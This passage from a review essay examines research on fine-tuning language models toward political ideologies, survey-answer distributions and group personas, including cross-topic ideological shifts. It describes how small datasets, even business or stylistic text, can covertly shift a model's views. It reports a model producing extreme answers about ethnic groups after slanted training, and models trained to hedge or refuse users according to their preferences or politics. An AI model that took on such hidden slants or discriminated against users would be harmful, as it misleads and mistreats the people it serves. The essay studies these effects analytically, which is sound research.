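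The larger model then wrote an instruction that each selected post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning pairs in which the answers were still people's own posts, often badly argued and inconsistent in style. For the DPO data, the larger model also wrote the answers, one in line with the intended ideology and one from the other party's point of view. It was told to match the length and argument points of the original. Without that instruction, the model in training might have learned to prefer long answers to short ones. SCALE Lab, the team's group at Brown University, has released the resulting triplets, about 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning. In the paper's appendix, the prompt for the right-leaning preferred answers specifies the Democratic view, but this must be a misprint, as the published examples are plainly conservative.

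In one of those examples, the instruction is to explain how one checks the credibility of sources. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer cross-checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites. Training on this triplet makes the model more likely to choose conservative media, but also less likely to cross-check. Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, later reused the data to measure such side effects.

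Agiza and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B using adapters of rank 16, with α at 32 and β at 0.1. They trained on a single graphics card in batches of 64 examples, so one pass through the right-leaning triplets took only 44 updates. In Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, Reda described the aim as overriding millions of dollars' worth of work on a model's behaviour with about a day on a laptop.

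Agiza and colleagues tested the models repeatedly during training. GPT-4 rated answers to five prompts on a scale from 0 (very left-leaning) to 20 (very right-leaning). Three prompts asked about the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and the other two, which were identical, asked about the model's own ideology. The models also took the Political Compass Test. After right-leaning training, Llama 3 8B's answers scored close to 20, and left-leaning training shifted them toward the left. The Political Compass results also moved in the intended directions. The results appear only in plots, with no table of scores or margins of error, so readers can see the direction of the shifts but not their exact size.

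A shift on the Political Compass Test can be misleading by itself. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports fine-tuning experiments on four kinds of task, each with a neutral and a politically loaded dataset. Fine-tuning changed the scores significantly, even when it trained few weights, but the political datasets did not shift them differently from the neutral ones. This objection does not apply to PoliTune's result, because two datasets moved the same starting model in opposite directions, and a side effect of fine-tuning itself should have moved it the same way both times.

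The models trained on human posts picked up the posts' faults. The left-leaning version of Mistral called itself a libertarian and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it". The DPO models wrote fluent, organised paragraphs, and Agiza and colleagues credit their preference data with the improvement. But the DPO data both added rejected answers and replaced people's posts with a larger model's prose. The researchers had proposed training on the synthetic answers without the rejected ones, which could have separated the two effects, but they report no results for it. I suspect most of the fluency comes from the cleaner prose.

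Fluent answers could also be inconsistent. One DPO model strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a view more common on the right, but justified it by citing stagnant wages and a more equitable economy.

The synthetic data also makes it less clear whose outlook the models acquired. Llama 3 70B wrote the answers using the social media posts as seeds and a prompt telling it that it supported one of the parties. PoliTune's best models were trained on those answers, so they learned a larger model's portrayal of Republicans and Democrats, including any stereotypes in it. The evaluation doesn't compare them with real members of either party. The data also covers many political subjects, so the tests can't show whether an outlook spreads to subjects outside the training data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) examines this by training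 on one subject at a time.

### Five positions instead of two

Training a model to distinguish left from right is a fairly easy goal. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to train models for five American political positions: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. For example, they define the progressive left as wanting to ban fossil fuels immediately, and the left wing as wanting to move to renewable energy over a decade.

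The researchers collected 250,760 statements by 447 politicians from a website that records politicians' positions. They grouped the politicians by which bills they had sponsored together in Congress, using a standard statistical method to give each one a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and a clustering program to divide the scores into five ranges. Kamala Harris scored 0.07, which placed her in the progressive left. Sponsorship shows whom politicians work with, not how urgent or uncompromising their demands are, so the groups in the data may not fit the definitions very well.

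The training combined four tasks:

- answering political questions, with about 21,800 pairs that OpenAI models made from the politicians' statements ("Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", with a matching question)
- ranking five statements on an issue from most to least agreeable
- filling in missing words in sentences from the Democratic and Republican platforms, or in centrist sentences written by GPT-4o
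- identifying the subjects of bills in Congress, where the correct answer is the same whatever the reader's politics

Paschalides and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with adapters in two stages. They first trained broadly left, right and centrist models, then refined the left and right models into two positions each. Starting from Phi-2 (a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they produced 15 fine-tuned models. They compared the starting model given a prompt naming the position, the fine-tuned model without that prompt, and the fine-tuned model with it.

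On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 to 10, naming the position alone put the progressive-left models 2.4 points to the left of the centrist ones. Fine-tuning widened the gap to 7.4 points. It was much less successful at separating positions on the same side. The conservative-right models ended up 1.9 points to the right of the right-wing ones, and the progressive-left models 1.0 point to the left of the left-wing ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. On this test, the training produced a clear left, centre and right, but not five distinct positions. Naming the position to a fine-tuned model added little and sometimes made neighbouring positions even harder to tell apart.

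The ranking test is hard to interpret because the paper contains contradictory results. According to the main text, fine-tuning made Llama 3's progressive-left and left-wing rankings slightly more alike, but in the appendix the correlation between them fell from 0.77 to 0.51.

In the last test, the models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills, and Paschalides and colleagues scored them by the same method as the politicians. They counted a model as matching its group if its score was within one standard deviation of the group's average. The ticks in their results table don't follow that rule, however, since some scores more than one standard deviation away have a tick. A recount from the published scores changes the picture:

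| Models that match their group, out of 15 | Starting model, position named | Fine-tuned, position not named | Fine-tuned, position named |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the ticks in the table | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| By the stated rule | 7 | 7 | 9 |

By the stated rule, fine-tuning alone produced no more matches than a prompt did. But it reduced the average distance from the group, from 1.30 to 1.04 standard deviations, mainly by correcting some large errors on the left wing. Naming the position after fine-tuning did not change that average. Each bill came with its sponsor's party, so a model could do fairly well by supporting its own side's bills without considering their content.

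### Belief or mimicry

Paschalides and colleagues published the final version of the study as *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* They consider the effects of explicit prompts often superficial, and hoped that training on several tasks would make a model internalise a position. The fine-tuned models took the appropriate side on questionnaires and bills without being told which side was theirs, so the training had stored that information in the weights and the models were doing more than reciting training sentences. But this doesn't show that they had internalised the position, because a model that had only learned to play a role wouldn't need to be told its side either.

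The condition without an explicit prompt also contained a cue. Every training example and test question came with a message telling the model that it had "a strong and unwavering political ideology" and must reflect only its own political views. A model could have learned to produce conservative opinions whenever that message appears and to behave as an ordinary assistant otherwise. Paschalides and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models without the message. They also did not test the starting models with the message alone, so its own effect is unknown.

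Even a neutral-looking question can give a model cues about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models, asked which answer the person posing a standard test question would want to hear, picked the Democratic-leaning option 75 percent of the time. A model's answers to a political questionnaire may therefore partly reflect its guess about the audience. One could check this with a conservative fine-tuned model by having the questioner appear progressive in some conversations and conservative in others. If the model's opinions changed to match the questioner, they would be hard to describe as beliefs.

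Answers are also weak evidence of what has changed inside the model. Tam found that a neutral-sounding assistant could keep its partisan structure. The reverse also seems possible, since a model that sounds partisan after fine-tuning may keep most of its old assistant behaviour and return to it when a user objects. Asking whether the model has a "belief" may be less useful than testing whether the outlook persists when the cue is gone, the audience changes or someone argues back. PoliTune has slightly better evidence on the cue, because the prompts it lists ask for the model's opinions without telling it that it is an ideologue. But all of them ask about politics directly, and none follows up with an objection.

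## Training on a group's survey answers

PoliTune's triplets indicate which answer a model should give, but not what proportion of the group would give it. Surveys record these proportions, and researchers can use them as the training target, so that a model answering as a Republican gives each available answer about as often as Republicans do.

Surveys also avoid the problem that a few heavy posters write most of a forum's text. Each respondent answers a question once, and pollsters weight the responses so that the sample resembles the population. CommunityLM used such a survey, but only to check its models.

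### From the top answer to the whole split

Suppose that 60 percent of a group favour a policy, 30 percent are undecided and 10 percent oppose it, and that a model gives these answers probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent. The model would pass a test that checks only the most common answer, even though it gives opposition one-fifth of its actual share.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch. If p is the group's proportion for an answer and q is the model's probability, then

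KL divergence = Σ p × log(p/q)

summed over the possible answers. In the example this gives

0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.08) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.02) ≈ −0.243 + 0.397 + 0.161 ≈ 0.31

The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the two sets of proportions are identical. Nearly all of the penalty here comes from the two minority views, and it grows quickly as the model's proportion for either view approaches zero. If the model gave the opponents 0.1 percent and added the difference to the majority, the divergence would almost double, to 0.60.

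Minimizing this divergence is equivalent to ordinary imitation training on data in which each answer appears as often as people gave it, since the two losses differ only by a constant. Training on only the most common answer would instead push the model towards 100/0/0.

### SubPOP

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on SubPOP, a dataset of American polls with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers. The 22 groups include Democrats, Southerners and college graduates. Each prompt describes a group and gives a multiple-choice question, and the training minimises the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the answer letters and the proportions of the group that chose each answer. The researchers trained only low-rank adapters, on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center.

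They scored the models by Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. It is the smallest possible total of probability moved times steps moved when turning one distribution into the other. Turning 90%/8%/2% into 60%/30%/10% means moving 0.22 by one step and 0.08 by two, a total of 0.38, or 0.19 if the whole scale counts as 1.

The test questions came from Pew surveys outside the training data and from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Lower scores are better.

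| | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

With a prompt alone, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, barely did better than giving every answer the same probability. After fine-tuning, it beat a prompted model ten times its size. On the Pew questions, fine-tuning reduced the distance between the model's predicted answers and the group's actual answers by 32 to 40 percent compared with the best prompt for each of four models. The abstract gives "up to 46%", which doesn't follow from the published scores. The remaining distance is still about three times what one would expect between two samples of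 people from the same group.

Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines the answers of several models, each fine-tuned on a different community's text. It identified the most common answer more often, cutting the error rate from 72.7 to 55.6 percent. But it predicted the full distribution of answers poorly. Its Wasserstein distance on the same questions was 0.285, which is worse than giving every option equal probability.

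More data helps, but with diminishing returns. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from training on all of it. Extrapolating from the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. If the extra data came from new questions, about 80,000 of them would be needed. A later collection drawn from 119 Pew surveys has only about 14,000.

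### How much the model learns about opinion

Some of the improvement may come from making an overconfident model less confident. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the answers of the American public as a whole. Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Adjusting the model's temperature alone, a single setting that flattens or sharpens all its probabilities, reduced the distance to 0.17, roughly half the gain. This adjustment can't change which answer the model ranks first, and it adds no knowledge of what Americans think about any particular issue.

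SubPOP provides better evidence that a model can learn about particular groups. Suh and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B one education level in the prompt and compared its answers with those of people at every level. If the model uses the label, its answers should match those of people at that level best, and match less well as the difference in education grows. The model showed this pattern only after fine-tuning, even though the training data covered just two of the six education levels. For groups outside the training data, fine-tuning closed an average of 43 percent of the gap between the prompted model's answers and resampled human answers, compared with 47 percent for groups in the data.

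Another way to check whether a model preserves disagreement is to measure how often two of its answers to the same question match. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, call this the collision probability. It equals the sum of the squared proportions, which is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 for the 60/30/10 group and about 0.82 for the 90/8/2 model, so the model's answers match 1.8 times as often as people's do. They proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence. In the example the gap is 0.36 and the limit is 0.56. Reducing the divergence towards zero must therefore bring the variety in the model's answers closer to the group's.

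They then fine-tuned four recent models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on three large surveys. Before training, the median ratio for three of the models was between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth model's ratio started close to 1, but a small amount of training raised it to 2.2 on the General Social Survey. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on a few hundred answers could therefore produce a more uniform group than the starting model would have.

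A model can have the right amount of variety but the wrong opinions, since one that answers 10/30/60 also has a collision probability of 0.46. Still, these results are a good reason to train on proportions. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, persona prompts often collapsed a group into a single stereotypical answer. OpinionGPT, fine-tuned on Reddit posts, often overstated disagreement instead. Both methods, however, made liberals and conservatives seem more uniform than they are.

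### Subgroups and small communities

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), Tan, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can combine what it has learned about separate traits. They used 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 questions from the World Values Survey. They trained seven open models on 50 subgroups, such as Malays, Muslims or women aged 25 to 34, and tested them on 48 combinations that were not in the training data, such as Indian Hindus. Unlike Suh and colleagues, they trained on each subgroup's most common answer.

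Average accuracy on the new combinations rose by 17.4 percentage points, from 45 to 62 percent. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 57.4 percent without this fine-tuning. But the test used the same 214 questions as the training, and on 49 of them all the subgroups had the same most common answer. A model could have improved a good deal by learning the usual Singaporean answer to each question. The main results include no comparison with a method that always gives that answer, so it's hard to tell how much the models learned about combining traits.

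Before fine-tuning, the models were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Fine-tuning improved accuracy for every subgroup in the detailed results, but unevenly. Accuracy rose from 44 to 67 percent for Indian Hindus and from 40 to 55 percent for Malays aged 55 to 64. Tan and colleagues conclude that training widened the disparity when measured by how far wrong the answers were. They divide the gap in error between the worst- and best-served subgroups by the error of the worst-served. Among the subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, the worst average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 and the best from 0.232 to 0.145. The relative gap therefore grew from 26 to 33 percent, although the absolute gap shrank from 0.081 to 0.070. Older Malays still had the least accurate personas after training.

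SubPOP's gains were more even, with fine-tuning closing 38 to 54 percent of the gap for each of its 22 groups. Suh and colleagues credit the equal number of training examples per group. Tan and colleagues also balanced their data, so balance alone can't be enough. Their subgroups were narrower, some with fewer than 40 respondents, and training on the most common answer discards minority answers within each subgroup. Tan and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to treat group membership as determining what a person believes.

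*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers far more groups, but with weaker evidence about what their members think. It has 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities and uses upvotes on comments as a measure of opinion. Lin and Wei argue for fitting models to communities as a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each user. None of the 17 models they tested did well. The best one picked the community's preferred comment 40 percent of the time, from an average of four options. Models had more trouble predicting how a community's preferences were split across all the comments. The best score was 0.17, on a scale where 1 means the model ranked the comments in the same order as the community and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. Models did worse on communities with fewer subscribers.

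These scores come from models from 2025 and earlier without fine-tuning, so they show how much room there is for training to improve them. Lin and Wei also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on their community data, and it predicted individuals' answers to social surveys better than a model prompted with descriptions of those individuals. Upvotes are a rough substitute for a poll. Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, so the researchers had to estimate the votes for and against, and a comment that more people see will collect more votes regardless of their opinion of it.

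### Which beliefs go together

Scoring a model one question at a time can miss a lot. Suppose a survey asks a group whether the government should raise taxes on the rich and whether it should cut welfare spending. Half the group says yes to each question, and the model also says yes to each half the time.

| Answers to the two questions | Group | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 5% | 25% |
| Higher taxes, no welfare cuts | 45% | 25% |
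| Welfare cuts, no higher taxes | 45% | 25% |
| No to both | 5% | 25% |

The group consists mostly of two opposed camps. The model matches the group's split on each question, but half of its simulated people hold combinations of views that only a tenth of the group holds. The KL divergence is zero for each question but 0.37 for the pairs of answers, which is more than in the earlier example. A campaign that used this model to look for voters who want both policies would expect five times as many as there are.

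The model's column comes from asking each question in a fresh conversation with the same prompt. Each answer is drawn independently, so there is no single respondent whose answers could fit together. SubPOP's training has the same limitation because it uses each group's totals for one question at a time, without showing which answers came from the same person.

Williams and colleagues tested a related pattern across groups rather than individuals. If groups that value family more also respect authority more, the simulated groups should show the same pattern. The researchers used the average answers of ten groups to calculate correlations between questions, then compared the models' correlations with the human ones. The correlations from two random halves of the real respondents matched almost perfectly, at 0.999. Persona prompts scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090. When the researchers combined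 the questions into 12 broad topics, persona prompts scored 0.240 and OpinionGPT −0.018, so the fine-tuned models did not reproduce the pattern at all.

Both methods did badly, which matters more than the gap between them. OpinionGPT was slightly better on a second measure, the average size of the errors in the question-by-question correlations. OpinionGPT is small and was not trained on survey answers, so its failure doesn't prove that training on them would fail too.

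Simulated people can be too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions, and training with DPO only partly corrected this. It also cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most people, unlike the politically engaged, hold political beliefs that are only loosely connected. A model that infers every opinion from a party label will therefore make ordinary voters' views look as consistent as activists' views. One possible remedy is to train on each respondent's whole questionnaire and have the model predict each answer from the earlier ones. This requires individual records instead of published totals.

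### People with unusual combinations of views

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that 44.5 percent of Americans in a Pew survey who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the opposite side. The researchers prompted seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to write statements for personas such as a liberal who supports more military spending. The models took the requested stance 9.7 percentage points less often when it was unusual for the persona's group. The gap was larger in politics, where 75.9 percent of statements took the requested stance when it was unusual for the group and 92.5 percent did when it was typical. Models sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion even though the prompt specified the opposite.

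Newer models still have this difficulty. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that models given a left-wing authoritarian persona adopted its left-wing views much more reliably than its authoritarian ones. The models almost always answered, so refusals don't explain the difference. According to *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), however, some models refuse personas they treat as contradictory. It is unclear whether the 9.7-point gap has narrowed since 2024.

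Fine-tuning can contribute to the problem. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026), a model trained to keep its personas consistent often gave a persona with conflicting views a single coherent ideology. The paper suggests that the training may have penalized genuine contradictions, and that the data contained too many ideologically typical people. Data from real survey respondents would include many people with less typical combinations of views, and the model could learn those combinations if the training kept each person's answers together.

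### From survey answers to arguments and actions

Training a model on multiple-choice survey answers may do little to change how it answers open questions. After training his model on survey answers, Jo asked it open questions, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. He generated 100 responses to each and saw no discernible difference from the starting model. Tan and colleagues found a small improvement. They used a model to judge whether their models' written answers or GPT-4.1's better matched the group's values, and fine-tuning raised their models' win rate by 2.2 percentage points on average. The gain on multiple-choice answers was 17.4 points, and for several models the change in written answers wasn't statistically significant.

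Even without fine-tuning, a model's multiple-choice answers can disagree with the arguments it writes. Liu and colleagues compared the side each model took on a multiple-choice question with the side it argued more reliably when prompted. The two sides matched 51.5 percent of the time, barely above chance. A researcher who wants a model to argue as a group's members do would probably need to train it on their arguments as well as their survey answers.

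Questions about a person's own opinions also can't always distinguish a member's view from an outsider's idea of it. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, used questions that members and outsiders are known to answer differently, such as whether Democrats would support violence to block Republican laws. They gave models long invented life-story interviews, averaging about 2,500 tokens, and the models' answers were up to 87 percent closer to those of real partisans than with earlier methods. The study used only prompting, but the same questions would be a useful test of a model fine-tuned on survey answers.

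*ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) trains models on behaviour instead of survey answers. Its 50 million training examples come from about 1.5 million advertisements on Meta's platforms, with tasks such as predicting which age group or American state an advertisement appeals to most. Regions that responded similarly to advertisements also tended to give similar survey answers (a correlation of 0.87), as did groups defined by age and gender (0.65). Models trained on these examples matched survey answers better than some models trained on opinion data. But the records show who received each advertisement, which depends partly on whom the advertiser chose to target. Bhattacharyya and colleagues corrected for the size of each group but not for targeting, so their models may have learned what advertisers believe about a group as well as how its members behave.

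## How training on one subject shifts views on others

PoliTune did not settle whether training a model on some subjects also changes its views on others. Researchers test this by training a model on one subject and asking it about others. A cross-topic shift is a change in a model's views on subjects absent from its fine-tuning data. If these shifts are large, someone who trains a model on a party's tax policy will also change its opinions on policing, perhaps without noticing.

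### Partisan answers about guns

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, started with Pew survey questions and had GPT-4 expand them to about 1,000 questions on each of six subjects, with a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, both now several generations old, on one side's answers about one subject at a time. Before training, they removed any question that also touched on one of the other five subjects. GPT-4 then labelled the models' new answers as left, neutral or right, which gives each subject a score:

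score = share of right-wing answers − share of left-wing answers

The score runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible shift is 2. These are the results of training on right-wing answers about guns, calculated from the published shares:

| Subject of the test | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | GPT-3.5 shift | Llama 2 7B shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and crime (trained) | −0.11 | +0.92 | +1.03 | +0.92 |
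| Economy | −0.78 | +0.80 | +1.58 | +0.93 |
| Race | −0.82 | +0.63 | +1.45 | +0.81 |
| Gender | −0.85 | +0.33 | +1.18 | +0.44 |
| Science | −0.52 | +0.50 | +1.02 | +0.01 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | +0.71 | +1.00 | 0.00 |

Training GPT-3.5 on right-wing answers about guns changed its answers about the economy from 87 percent left-wing to 87 percent right-wing. Its economy score moved further than its guns score because it had started out fairly evenly split on guns. Its starting point also makes left-wing training look weaker than it was. Left-wing answers about guns moved its economy score only 0.20 to the left, but the score was already so far left that it could have moved at most 0.22.

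Llama 2 was much less consistent. Training on guns left its scores on immigration and science almost unchanged, and training on right-wing answers about immigration moved it 0.20 to the left on guns. How much training on one subject shifted views on another therefore depended heavily on the model and the pair of subjects.

The test also encouraged partisan answers by telling the models to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", with neutral as one of the permitted leanings. The scores therefore mostly measure which side a model takes when told to take one, and an ordinary user would probably have seen less of the change. The use of GPT-4 both to write the training answers and to grade the results is a smaller worry, because three human annotators agreed with its labels reasonably well, and Chen and colleagues repeated the test with statements from the Political Compass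 Test and a different model judge. In the repeat, right-wing training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the subject of the training data, and Llama 2 by 0.03 to 0.34.

These effects required little data. Training on a hundred left-wing answers about gender brought Llama 2's scores on race and the economy close to −1. The effect also persisted when the researchers mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender into 52,000 general training examples.

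### Sober answers about economics

The answers in that experiment were openly political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat tested whether drier material has the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers in academic prose to 200 economics questions. The dataset has right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions. One question asks what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer stresses the cost of taxing capital and supports taxes on consumption, while the left-leaning answer stresses the concentration of wealth and supports progressive taxation.

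The researchers then asked the models about ten other subjects, and a model judge placed each answer between 0 (right) and 1 (left). They defined the shift as

shift = fine-tuned model's mean score − starting model's mean score

A negative shift is a move to the right, the reverse of the sign in the guns table, and the scale is half as long. The mean cross-topic shift was −0.19 after right-leaning training and +0.17 after left-leaning training. On economics questions that were not in the training data, the shifts were −0.23 and +0.26, so a large part of the effect carried over to other subjects. The published results by subject, which average slightly more than the overall means, include these:

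| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

Graham and colleagues also asked about subjects such as jigsaw puzzles, where a political shift was unlikely, and the scores barely moved. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning had disturbed the judge's scores regardless of subject.

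Training on the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right on all ten subjects. The researchers think that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to the model's default. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may lean left, and even-handed answers may pull it towards the middle. Its economics answers scored 0.54 before balanced training and 0.50, the midpoint of the scale, afterwards.

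The researchers also built datasets that resemble what a company might use. Two contained 62 questions on business and finance, with answers leaning right in one and left in the other. The right-leaning set shifted the model by −0.14 and the left-leaning set by +0.13, or 73 and 78 percent of the shifts from the academic data. A third contained 50 questions about workplace policy. When a manager proposes five days a week in the office, for example, its answer emphasises the burden on caregivers and disabled employees. This dataset moved the model 0.15 to the left, 90 percent of the shift from left-leaning economics. A slant in practical advice can therefore shift a model's views on other subjects, but the researchers added the slant deliberately, so it remains unclear how often real business data has one.

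Averages also hide some extreme answers. The researchers asked eight open questions about ethnic groups, immigrants, gay marriage and similar subjects, in the form "What do you think about...?", and sampled 20 answers to each. A model judge labelled 28 percent of answers as extreme for the model trained on right-leaning economics, 1 percent for the left-leaning model and none for the starting model.

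### The same examples in a prompt

To test whether fine-tuning added much that a prompt could not, Graham and colleagues gave the starting model five of the training examples in its system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all subjects. On economics, this worked almost as well as fine-tuning, with shifts of −0.22 and +0.22.

On the other ten subjects, right-leaning examples in the prompt produced a mean shift of only −0.01, about 5 percent of the effect of fine-tuning, and they moved answers on criminal justice slightly to the left. Left-leaning examples produced a mean shift of +0.15, more than three-quarters of the effect of fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning shifts views on other subjects much more than prompting does, but their evidence comes mostly from the right-leaning model. GPT-4.1 already leans left by default, which may explain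 why left-leaning examples had a larger effect.

The comparison is also uneven because fine-tuning used 200 examples and the prompt used only five. A longer prompt might have closed some of the gap. Fine-tuning may still be necessary for the extreme answers, which the prompts did not reproduce.

### Checks on the economics result

The model judge could have mistaken an academic tone for a conservative opinion. To rule this out, the researchers turned 159 questions into choices between a right-leaning and a left-leaning option, so that no judge was needed to score the answers. The right-leaning model chose the left-leaning option 23 percent of the time, the balanced model 60 percent and the left-leaning model 84 percent.

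The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Right-leaning economics shifted it by −0.04, left-leaning economics by +0.09, and balanced economics by −0.06, so the balanced data moved it further right than the right-leaning data did. On the forced choices, however, right-leaning economics had by far the largest effect, cutting the share of left-leaning choices from 39 to 21 percent. The direction of the result seems to hold in Gemma, but its size depends a lot on the test.

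Another check used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and real Americans' answers to them. Graham and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers matched those of Democrats and Republicans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4.1 started out 0.047 closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics raised it to 0.072. Both shifts are small. The right-leaning model's match with Republicans rose from 0.662 to 0.703, but its match with Democrats did not fall, which would be unexpected if it had simply changed sides. The change may partly reflect its answers becoming less lopsided, which can bring a model closer to both parties at once.

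When the researchers mixed the 200 economics examples with 200 neutral answers about programming, productivity and practical tasks, the shifts shrank, but unequally. The mean shift from right-leaning economics fell to −0.02, and only two of the ten subjects still showed a clear effect. The shift from left-leaning economics halved to +0.10 and remained clear on all ten. Llama 2 had kept its slant even when its partisan examples were diluted far more, but that experiment used five times as many of them, and they were more openly political.

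### Style, sports teams and fruit

Data with no policy content might also shift a model's political views. In an informal experiment, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 passages from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini rated almost all of the rewritten passages as politically neutral. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass Test. The effect was weaker but still present when half the passages kept their original wording. GPT-4o-mini both rewrote the passages and checked them for bias, so it may have missed opinions it introduced. The test is also weak evidence here, because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that fine-tuning on political data had no more effect than fine-tuning on neutral data.

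In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 examples each, in which the model names its favourite sports team. One copy named teams from the American South and the other named teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. He then asked both models to rate their support, from 0 to 9, for nine policies, parties and other political matters.

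Both models' answers changed considerably, but in much the same way. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms and of abortion. The starting model rated its support for the immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5, while both fine-tuned models often rated it at 0. Neither model moved clearly towards one party. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, since the starting model usually denied having any, or that it may have made them less coherent. For example, the Southern model sometimes rated gay marriage at 1 and then wrote that it had meant to give a 9.

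The association Terry was counting on does exist in at least one other model. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that the ChatGPT of that time showed similar patterns of refusal for users who said they were Dallas Cowboys fans and users who said they were conservatives. But inferring users' politics from their favorite team is different from adopting those politics, and Qwen may not have learned the association as strongly.

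Another informal experiment tested whether favouritism spreads. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to help users who liked the same fruit as the model and to hedge or refuse when users preferred another. The model sometimes hedged in the same way when told that it was a Democrat and the user a Republican, but not when the user's description only hinted at the party. The researchers judged this from individual examples and did not measure how often it happened. In a separate version, they trained the model to agree with users who shared its tastes and contradict those who didn't. This behaviour did not carry over at all to philosophy questions or film preferences.

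### Who would write this?

One explanation for cross-topic shifts is that fine-tuning makes the model more like the sort of person who would have written the training data. The people who argue for lower taxes on capital also tend to have views on prisons, and the model has read a great deal by such people. Its answers on a new subject would then follow

p(answer) = Σ p(answer | kind of writer) × p(kind of writer | training data)

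summed over the kinds of writer the model can represent.

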